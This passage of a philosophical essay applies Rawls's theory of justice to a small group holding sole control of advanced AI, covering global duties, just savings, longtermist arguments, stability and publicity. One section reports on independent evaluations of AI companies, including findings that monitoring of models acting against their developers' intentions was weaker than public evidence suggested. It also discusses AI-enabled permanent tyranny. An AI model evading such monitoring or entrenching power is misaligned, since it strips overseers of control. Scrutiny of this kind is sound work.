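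The controllers could avoid this conclusion by giving up worldwide power and letting other countries build and run their own AI. They would then owe those countries only what any rich country owes. But this would weaken the argument that sole control is safer, because people in other countries could build dangerous systems and cause a catastrophe. If the controllers instead monitor people everywhere and stop them from building such systems, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest a leading actor might have to do, they exercise power over everyone. Anyone who defends sole control because it makes the whole world safer therefore has to accept that the controllers have duties to everyone in it.

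Those duties would cover political rights as well as money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some supporters of worldwide justice separated Rawls's principle on distribution from his principles on political rights, since there is no world state for people to vote in. A worldwide controller of AI would make that separation hard to defend. If its control forms a basic structure, Rawls's first principle applies before the difference principle, and people everywhere could demand a say over the AI before anyone discussed how much to pay them.

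A worldwide difference principle would not necessarily require equal payments either. It could allow residents more than $2,490 if this raised the prospects of the poorest, for example because residents did work that increased the total. A payment of $60,000 would be hard to justify this way, because residents receive it whether or not they work.

### Benevolent absolutism and world government

Rawls uses the term "benevolent absolutism" for a regime that honors human rights but denies its members "a meaningful role in making political decisions". In one passage he writes that it honors most human rights, and in two others he leaves out the word "most". Either way, he does not count it as a well-ordered society, so it is not a full member of what he calls the Society of Peoples.

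A benign worldwide controller could easily meet Rawls's deliberately modest standard for human rights, which includes the means of subsistence, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion, personal property, and treating similar cases alike. A controller that paid everyone $2,490, left their religions alone and applied its rules consistently might satisfy all of these and still be a benevolent absolutism, because nobody outside the group could influence its decisions. It might even be a democracy at home. Under sole control with elections, residents could vote to revoke the license, but people in other countries could not.

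Rawls gives a benevolent absolutism the right to defend itself against invasion. A worldwide controller could not invoke this right against people who wanted a say, since they would not be invaders.

The controller could improve its position by consulting the people it governs. Rawls accepts some societies that are not democracies, which he calls decent. In their consultation hierarchies, representatives of different groups speak for their members before the government decides. Officials must sincerely believe that the law serves the common good and be willing to defend it in public. They may not dismiss dissenters as simply incompetent, so a controller could not reject objections on the ground that only experts understand AI. If a group represents women's basic interests, most of its members must be women. A controller that adopted such rules would be better than a benevolent absolutism,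 but Rawls designed them for a people with a shared idea of justice, which the world lacks.

Rawls also opposes a world government. Following Kant, he thinks it would be either a worldwide despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil wars as regions fought for their freedom. Kant believed that laws lose force as the territory they cover grows. AI might remove this weakness by letting a central authority watch distant regions and enforce its rules there without relying on local officials. The empire would then be less fragile but easier to run as a despotism, because revolt would no longer limit what its rulers could do.

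Bostrom and colleagues are more open to world government than Rawls is. They recommend more research on it because they fear that countries will otherwise fail to coordinate against dangerous technologies. Rawls instead proposes limited organizations for trade, lending and collective decisions, which peoples join because they benefit. Larger peoples would contribute more and receive more. These organizations could condemn serious human rights violations and, in grave cases, impose sanctions or even intervene with force.

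An AI organization on this model could inspect the most dangerous systems and guarantee access to the others without governing its members. It would need to share out real decisions. If the 1,000 controlling posts were divided among countries in proportion to population, the country in the example would get about 41. The other 959 would go to people from other countries, but unless those countries could replace them, the world would still have 1,000 unaccountable rulers.

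### What countries proposed in 2025 and 2026

International proposals have so far offered poor countries much less than this. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes evidence without prescribing policy, and every country can speak in the dialogue. Neither body can give a country access to a model or overrule a developer. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, presenting it partly as a way to keep a few countries and companies from monopolizing AI. In September 2025 the US government told the UN Security Council that it rejected centralized international control of AI.

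The largest of these proposals by funding came from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who called in February 2026 for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI skills, data and computing power. Divided among the 800 million poorest people, that would be a one-time payment of less than $4 each. The payments in the running example would total $3 billion in under 80 minutes. A public-interest partnership called Current AI, launched at a summit in Paris in February 2025, started with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The public wealth funds that OpenAI and Senator Sanders have proposed are far larger, but they would pay only the citizens of one country.

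Guterres's fund is the kind of help Rawls's duty of assistance calls for, because it aims to let countries do more for themselves. But shared among 100 countries, it would give each only $30 million, while Anthropic alone has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. Carvalho's proposal for separate AI systems outside the United States would spread control more widely, but he has advanced countries in mind, and the poorest would gain only if those countries shared what they built.

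For now, openly published models such as DeepSeek's R1 may do more for poor countries than any of these proposals. A university in Kenya with enough computing power can run such a model, adapt it to local languages and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Under sole control of advanced AI, the university could no longer do this with the most capable systems, and a defender of sole control would have to offer the university something at least as good.

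## Weighing claims made for future generations

Another defense of sole control is that it would benefit future generations. On this view, a small, unconstrained group could invest more and act more safely than an elected legislature. Later generations would then be far richer, or would exist when they otherwise might not. Residents who gave up income or political power would be sacrificing them for their descendants.

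### Why saving needs its own principle

The difference principle can't determine how much one generation should save for the next, because saving makes later generations richer and they can't send anything back. Under a rule that always favored the worst off, the earliest and poorest generation would therefore save nothing, or too little to build the institutions that liberty depends on.

Under utilitarianism, poor generations might have to make heavy sacrifices for much richer ones, because an investment that pays off for centuries can benefit so many people that it outweighs almost any hardship today. Rawls rejects this result without claiming that later people matter less. He thinks it unjust to discount a benefit merely because it comes later, since the living would be exploiting their position in time.

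In section 44 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls uses the original position to ask how much each generation should save for later ones. The parties know that they are contemporaries, but not which generation they belong to. They must agree on a just savings principle, which sets a rate of saving for each level of wealth, with lower rates for poorer societies. To find a fair rate, they imagine themselves as parents and balance what they would set aside for their children and grandchildren against what they would feel entitled to claim from their own parents and grandparents.

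It is hard to explain why self-interested parties would agree to save for later generations at all. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that. In 1971 Rawls assumed that each party represents a family line and cares about its descendants. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, recounts Jane English's objection that this assumption builds the conclusion into the premises. Rawls later dropped it. His final version requires the parties to choose a savings schedule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Since they do not know which generation is theirs, they must follow the schedule too.

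This leaves a problem for the first generation, which saves without inheriting any savings. In Picchio's illustration, every generation has an income of 2 if nobody saves. If they follow Rawls's schedule, the first has 1, the second 3, and all later ones 5. Under maximin, the parties compare the worst income without saving, 2, to the worst with it, 1, and choose not to save. Picchio proposes the opposite rule, maximax, under which they choose the option with the best possible outcome. He argues that this is reasonable when the parties cannot estimate their chances, have much to gain, and face no outcome they would find very hard to accept. His argument therefore works only if saving is a light burden for the first generation.

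### When a society has saved enough

The savings rate Rawls requires eventually falls to zero. A society must accumulate capital, including knowledge, culture and skills as well as machines, until it can support just institutions in which everyone can exercise the basic liberties. After that, justice requires each generation only to maintain those institutions and their material base, though people may save more for other reasons.

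Rawls thought a society could reach this target without being very rich. He wrote that beyond some point great wealth is more likely to be a hindrance, "a meaningless distraction at best". The country in the running example is rich enough for the basic liberties to take priority, so it has surely also passed the target. Its residents owe their successors working courts, schools and elections, but not a higher income.

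### Lower payments for faster growth

Suppose the controllers offer to pay residents $45,000 a year instead of $60,000 and invest the $5.1 trillion this saves. The payment would then grow by 5% a year instead of 3%.

| Years from now | $60,000 growing at 3% | $45,000 growing at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| 15 | about $93,500 | about $93,600 |
| 30 | about $146,000 | about $194,000 |

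The payments are equal after *t* years if 45,000 × 1.05ᵗ = 60,000 × 1.03ᵗ. This gives *t* = ln(4/3)/ln(1.05/1.03), or about 15 years.

A 75-year-old resident who lives for another ten years would receive about $122,000 less in total and never see the gain. A 20-year-old would make up the early losses after about 27 years and gain from then on. The plan mostly moves income from one part of a young person's life to another, but it takes income from the old and gives it to people who will be much richer. Rawls objects to making the 75-year-old poorer for the sake of those living on the payment in 30 years, who would have $146,000 even without the plan, more than twice what she could have now.

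Under Rawls's rule on excessive saving, a rate above the just one must "on balance mitigate the burden of those bearing this hardship". The controllers would have to show that the people who bear the cost would be even worse off if the country saved less. They can't show this for the 75-year-old, because she could have had $60,000.

Rawls illustrates the rule with John Maynard Keynes's remark that Europe built up its capital before the First World War because wealth went to people who invested it instead of spending it. Rawls reads this as a claim that workers at the time would have been worse off under any other arrangement. Whether or not the claim is true, it is the right kind of argument, because it defends the arrangement by its effect on those workers and not by the comfort of later generations.

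A defender of sole control could correctly point out that $45,000 is still more than the $40,000 that shared control pays. The objection therefore counts against the savings plan rather than sole control itself. The controllers could also exempt older residents. If a quarter of the population kept the full $60,000, three quarters of the money would still be available to invest.

### Whether extra saving is unjust

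Rawls permits saving beyond the target, but Gaspart and Gosseries (2007), in *Are generational savings unjust?*, argue that his followers should in principle consider it unfair. A generation that can leave its successors more than it inherited could give the surplus to its own worst off instead. The objection applies even to parents who go without things for their children's sake, though they do not appear to wrong anyone, because their poorer contemporaries could have used the money and may be worse off than anyone in the next generation.

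Suppose the 3% growth depends on investing $5,000 per resident each year, and that without this investment the payment would stay at $65,000 forever. The lowest payment in any generation would then be $65,000 without growth, compared with $60,000 under 3% growth and $45,000 under the controllers' plan. Maximin across generations therefore selects the economy that does not grow. Gaspart and Gosseries allow exceptions, and the objection would not apply to growth that costs today's worst off nothing.

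Picchio reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same theory. He adds a principle to the parties' list requiring every generation, without end, to leave the next one richer. Incomes in his illustration become 1, 3, 4 and eventually more than 5, so this principle beats Rawls's under maximax. But maximax would also seem to favor keeping every generation poor to make the last one enormously rich. Picchio replies that members of an ongoing society cannot picture themselves as its last generation, a restriction that conveniently removes the objection. His principle would not help the controllers much, because it sets rates low enough not to burden anyone and the $60,000 payment already grows.

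### Giving up liberty for later generations

Controllers might ask for power instead of money, arguing that voters are shortsighted and people not yet born cannot vote. Rawls partly agrees. He does not treat a public decision about saving as sacred, especially since the people it may harm are absent. If the decision is unjust enough, citizens may resist it through civil disobedience, and officials may even try to get around it. But he thinks a government with the power to overrule voters on saving would normally cause more injustice than it prevented. A controller could therefore protest against a reckless budget but would not gain the right to decide it alone.

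The controllers also cannot invoke section 82 of *A Theory of Justice*. That section lets a society deny equal liberties only to reach conditions in which everyone can enjoy them, and the country has already reached those conditions.

The duty to later generations is itself a reason to keep elections, because each generation must pass on its just institutions intact. If residents gave up elections for a larger economy, their grandchildren would be richer but unable to vote, and they would have had no say in the exchange.

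### The argument from vast future populations

The strongest argument made for future generations concerns whether they will exist, not how rich they will be. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers the roughly ten trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If 10 billion people could live around each star, more than ten trillion possible lives would be lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

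Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first, even though this argument seems to make speed the most important goal. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of ever settling them is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The difference between 3% and 5% growth hardly matters by comparison.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Their most cautious estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion people in each century, which gives 100 trillion future people. On that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a million lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future people, which is ten billion times larger.

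In the running example, suppose that a catastrophe would kill everyone and the danger lasts ten years. Sole control lowers the risk over that period by about 4.5 percentage points compared with shared control. With 100 trillion people to come, that amounts to 4.5 trillion expected lives. A defender of sole control could reasonably ask how the political liberties of 340 million people could outweigh so many lives. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that when the stakes are very high, minor moral constraints and personal prerogatives give way, as the freedom to enjoy luxuries does in wartime.

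Neither work argues for central control, and Greaves and MacAskill describe a danger that counts against it. An authoritarian leader with the first superintelligent AI could use AI police to prevent rebellions and an AI army to rule out a coup. The leader could make the regime last as long as civilization by handing power to an AI with the same goals. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, a 0.5% yearly chance of such a takeover would cancel the safety advantage of sole control.

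The size of the future also depends on the danger ending. If the yearly risks stayed the same forever, humanity would last an average of 100 years under sole control and about 67 under shared control, both far short of a million years. If the danger does end, it can justify only temporary control. A defender of sole control could answer that only permanent sole control would end the danger, but this is a much stronger claim than saying that sole control is half a percentage point safer this year.

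### Whether possible people have a claim

Under Rawls's theory, extinction has to count differently from slow growth because it would destroy every just institution. Each generation must maintain those institutions even after it has reached the savings target, and that includes preventing extinction.

Some of this maintenance is cheap and doesn't require anyone to give up a vote. Greaves and MacAskill report that by 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on a survey that tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide. Detecting nearly all the remaining asteroids over ten kilometers wide would cost at most another $1.2 billion, or about $3.50 per resident in the running example. They also cite a cautious estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems, a one-time cost of about $735 per resident, would reduce the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century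 by at least 1%.

Longtermists and Rawlsians can therefore agree on a good deal of spending on safety, but they disagree about why extinction is bad. For a utilitarian like the one Bostrom describes, every worthwhile life that never begins is a loss, so doubling the possible population doubles the reason to protect it. Rawls's principles set fair terms among people who live at some time, and a person who never exists has no complaint under them. The principles give a strong reason to keep a just society going, but that reason does not grow with the number of people habitable stars could support. Critics may fairly see this as a gap in the theory, since losing a million years of free societies seems worse than losing a century of them.

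Some philosophers also doubt that large numbers can override other duties. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the principle that high stakes make moral constraints insignificant. He also appeals to the non-identity problem, which arises because major policies change who is born. If a policy leads to a worse future, another policy usually would not have made the people in it better off, because they would not have existed. Greaves and MacAskill answer that this reasoning would remove most of the case for fighting climate change, which will mainly harm people not yet born. Rawls's savings principle largely avoids the problem because it requires each generation to leave just institutions to its successors, whoever they turn out to be.

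Even Greaves and MacAskill do not think that benefits to future generations justify everything. They conclude that the good effects of the French Revolution could not have justified the guillotine, partly because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good without committing a serious wrong. Defenders of sole control would have to show that their case is a rare exception, in which no elected government could make AI nearly as safe. If they succeeded, a longtermist might accept permanent control to secure a long future. Rawls would accept only as much control as free institutions needed to survive, and only for as long as they needed it.

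## Testing whether people could live with the arrangement

Rawls would ask whether people could live willingly under the controllers' power once they understood how it worked and their own place in it. He would ask this even if the controllers were kind, paid every resident $60,000 a year, left elections alone and never used the AI against anyone. He tested his own principles in the same way, because the parties in the original position choose terms that the citizens they represent will have to keep for life.

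### Keeping an agreement for life

In section 29 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguishes what people can rationally choose from what they can agree to. A man who bets his savings may intend to win them back if he loses, but someone who enters an agreement in good faith must have reason to believe that they will keep it even if it goes badly for them. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the strains of commitment. *Strains of commitment* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) explains that these strains matter because the parties permanently bind the people they represent to one scheme of cooperation.

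Rawls used this argument against utilitarianism, which can require people who have little to accept even less for their whole lives because others gain more. The argument applies only partly to sole control, since residents have more income there than under the alternatives. But they must still accept for life that other people decide what the AI does in their schools, clinics and police stations, however strongly they come to disagree.

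Other arrangements impose strains too. Carl, who lives on the payment, would have $20,000 a year less under shared control and might find that hard to forgive. Rawls says the parties would have to disregard the strains if every option carried similar ones. But under shared control, Carl could vote for candidates who promised a higher payment. Under sole control, a resident who disliked a decision about AI could only ask the controllers to reconsider or try to end the whole arrangement.

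### Resentment, withdrawal and the social minimum

In a late restatement of his theory, Rawls describes two ways people react to terms that are too demanding. Some become "sullen and resentful" and are ready to use violence when an occasion arises. Others grow distant from political society and retreat into private life. They no longer think of its principles as their own, though they are not hostile.

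The philosopher Jeremy Waldron showed why this distinction matters for payments. Rawls had suggested that people who want to maximize average welfare above a guaranteed minimum might be unknowingly using the difference principle to set that minimum. In a 1986 essay, Waldron proposed instead that society should guarantee what people need for a decent life, because it can't expect them to keep to terms that give them less. Rawls accepted the correction. Controllers could welcome Waldron's standard, since $60,000 covers far more than anyone's essential needs.

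Rawls replied that a minimum based on needs prevents violent resentment but may not keep people from withdrawing. For that, even the worst off must be able to see themselves as full members of society. He thought this required a minimum based on reciprocity, where the better off gain only in ways that help those who have less.

Well-paid residents with no say over AI would be much more likely to withdraw from politics than to riot. They might stop following debates about the police systems because following them changes nothing, and their children might grow up treating AI policy as something they can't control.

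A defender of sole control could point out that many people in democracies ignore politics too, and that Rawls does not blame them. Under shared control, Carl would still live on a payment and have little to give in return. Both points are fair, so the two arrangements may differ only in degree. The country could measure the difference by trying each arrangement in some regions and comparing how many residents join advisory boards, file complaints, or can name a decision that officials changed because people objected. If residents under sole control did as well on these measures, the argument from withdrawal would be much weaker.

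### Whether the controllers could accept a resident's place

Rawls expected the better off to be the most likely to break just terms. Their positions of authority give them more opportunity and temptation to do so, even though the terms are not very demanding for them. Under shared control, a controller would still receive $10 million a year. She might hate the change, but she could hardly claim that nobody could accept such a burden in good faith.

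One way to find out what controllers think of a resident's position is to offer them part of it. Each controller could choose either to keep her $1 billion and give up any say over the AI, or to keep her share of control and live on $60,000 a year. If she chose control, she could no longer credibly tell residents that income matters most. The choice would not show how much money a resident's vote is worth, because her share of control is much larger than any resident's vote.

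She might explain that she trusts her own judgment and doubts other people's. But in the original position she does not know which group she belongs to, so she would have to accept a rule that might give the final say to someone whose judgment she doubts.

The controllers' successors would also have to be kind. Rawls calls a conception of justice stable if people who grow up under its institutions come to support those institutions for their own sake. Those people include the next controllers, who would grow up expecting to have the final say. If each generation of controllers had a 90% chance of raising successors who kept the terms, the chance that five generations in a row would do so would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

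### What everyone would have to know

Rawls requires principles of justice to work when everyone knows them. He calls this condition publicity and describes three levels of it:

- Citizens know the principles and have good reason to believe that their institutions satisfy them.
- They know the general facts about society on which the choice of principles rests.
- They can find the complete justification if they want to read it.

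Rawls hoped that a society that reached all three levels would be free of ideology, by which he meant the false beliefs people need in order to accept their roles.

Residents might support sole control because they believe no elected government could pay them more than $40,000. But suppose most of the gap exists because controllers and investors are holding out for sole control. If residents would withdraw their support after learning this, the arrangement depends on their ignorance and fails the condition.

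Kind controllers might be tempted to deceive residents for their own good, for example by setting up advisory panels and letting the members believe that their advice decides things. Rawls similarly bars utilitarians from raising average welfare by teaching people to believe in a principle other than utility.

Publicity still allows some secrets. A tax office can hide the dates of surprise inspections, because taxpayers can know that inspections happen and why the dates are secret. By the same reasoning, controllers could keep a weapon recipe secret under a published rule about dangerous information, but they could not hide evidence that their safeguards had failed.

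### What AI companies and the US government disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should behave, in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Anyone can compare these rules with a model's answers, but Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialized models do not fully fit its constitution. Users also cannot tell from their own conversations how a model behaves when it works unsupervised inside the company, so the public relies on company reports and on the few outsiders allowed to check them.

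The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes what the company redacts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions was low, though mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful member of the public would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

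In October Anthropic offered better terms. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. The company said it cannot publish everything itself because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It gave up its veto over METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require redactions.

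Anthropic soon used that right in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacting most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative because, it said, the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything was removed.

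The public could accept secrecy that protects a training method from rivals, but it is harder to justify hiding how unsure the company was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may have been true, but it left out a doubt that would have been little use to a competitor. The omission could matter for safety, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

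OpenAI gave outsiders less access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. A safety researcher told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI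 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thought it did not meet Altman's pledge.

Apollo Research reported in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI's terms gave it the right to explain publicly the limits of its work. That right proved valuable less than three weeks later, when Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Outside researchers quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. The public cannot yet tell who is right, but it knows about the dispute and so will know not to read a report on one part of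 one model as a report on the whole company.

All these terms depend on the companies' consent. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law.

The US government has been less open about its rules than either company. The companies publish rules but withhold some of the evidence about whether they follow them. The Trump administration has kept its testing framework secret, so citizens cannot check whether officials apply it fairly.

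Sole control could make some disclosure easier. Anthropic said it made its November redactions to avoid helping other developers, and a group with no competitors at home would have less reason to worry about that. But the controllers would stay in sole control partly because nobody else knew how to build their systems. The more they published about how the systems work, the more easily others could compete. They could meet Rawls's condition without publishing instructions for building the systems, but residents would then have to rely on outsiders who had seen the evidence, and kind controllers would have to let those outsiders report bad news.

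### Envy that Rawls calls excusable

The parties in the original position ignore envy when they choose principles. Rawls then has them check whether a society built on those principles would produce so much envy that people stopped supporting just institutions. If it would, they must reconsider their choice.

Rawls defines envy as hostility toward people who have more, strong enough that the envious person would accept a loss to reduce their advantage. It differs from resentment, which is a complaint about injustice. If Carl objects that the controllers have no right to decide alone how the police use AI, a defender of the arrangement cannot dismiss his objection as envy. But even envy can be excusable if the gap between people is so large that it damages the self-respect of those with less and nobody could reasonably expect them to feel otherwise.

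In section 81 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls names conditions that make outbreaks of envy likely. People doubt their own worth and feel powerless, they often encounter painful reminders in social life of how much less they have than others, and they see no constructive way to improve their position. Sole control of advanced AI could easily create all of these conditions. A resident who lost her profession to the AI might use the controllers' system to book a doctor, help her son with algebra and ask why her benefits had changed. Each time, she would be using a system that had made its controllers vastly richer than her and that she could not influence.

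Rawls also describes what limits envy. People belong to many associations, each with its own standards, and mostly compare themselves with others in the same group. The better off can avoid flaunting what they have. Kind controllers could live modestly and pay for choirs, chess clubs and gardens where residents earned one another's respect. This might support self-respect and ease daily comparisons quite well, but it would not give residents a constructive way to change how the AI governs them.

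Residents would still have a destructive option. They could elect a legislature that revoked the license, at a cost of perhaps $20,000 a year each. People who feel humiliated sometimes accept such a loss, though defenders of sole control tend to assume that nobody would vote for it. Rawls mentions resignation and apathy as the alternative. This would keep the controllers in place, but it is close to the withdrawal that counts as a failure under the strains of commitment. He admitted that even the inequalities his principle permits might be too great for stability.

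### Contentment under a kind ruler

Most people in history had no say in who ruled them, and many of them had good lives. A defender of sole control can argue that residents would be luckier than nearly all of these people, since they would marry, worship, learn the violin and trust controllers who had never let them down. If residents were content, it would seem presumptuous to tell them it was the wrong kind of contentment.

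Surveys from China give this reply some support. Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center interviewed more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016, a period of fast economic growth. In 2016, more than 90% said they were satisfied with the central government. In the United States, only about a fifth of people told the Pew Research Center in 2015 that they trusted the federal government always or most of the time.

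Some of the Chinese respondents may have been hiding their views. The political scientists Erin Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested for this with list experiments, in which people report how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Two groups see the same list, except that one group's list has an extra, sensitive statement. If that group agrees with 2.6 statements on average and the other with 2.0, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one. Support for the Chinese Communist Party was above 90% when the researchers asked directly, but between 50% and 70% when they used lists. They consider even the lower figures an upper bound, because some people may still have been afraid.

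These results do not refute the reply, since support of 50% to 70% would still be high for a government that people cannot vote out. But satisfaction with a government differs from support for the system that put it in power. Many Americans distrust their government, yet Adserà and colleagues found that Americans value elections highly.

Kind controllers would not punish critics, so residents would have less reason to hide their views than people in China do. They might still hesitate to criticize the people who pay them, especially if they answered surveys through the controllers' systems. Controllers who wanted to know whether residents were content would therefore need open and frequent criticism. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not get harshly criticized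 almost every day.

Rawls's answer to the reply is that a society should be stable for the right reasons, meaning that people support its terms because they think them fair. Where people merely acquiesce, their support depends on the balance of power or on what they get out of the arrangement. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the Saudi government announced about $130 billion in new spending, much of it on housing, jobs and benefits. Its rulers were evidently unwilling to rely on people's loyalty without the money.

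In a good year, support based on the fairness of the terms would look the same as support based only on money. Suppose a technical failure halved the payment to $30,000 for two years. Residents who thought the terms were fair would want to know whether the controllers were sharing the loss, and might accept hardship if they were, but those who had supported the controllers only for the money would have no reason to keep supporting them.

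Rawls cannot prove to someone who rejects his view of citizens as free and equal that contentment is not enough. Even so, the appeal to contentment is only a weak reason to prefer sole control to shared control, since people can also be content where they have a say. It would favor sole control only if an extra $20,000 a year made people more content than having a say did, and surveys of satisfaction with a government do not measure whether it would.
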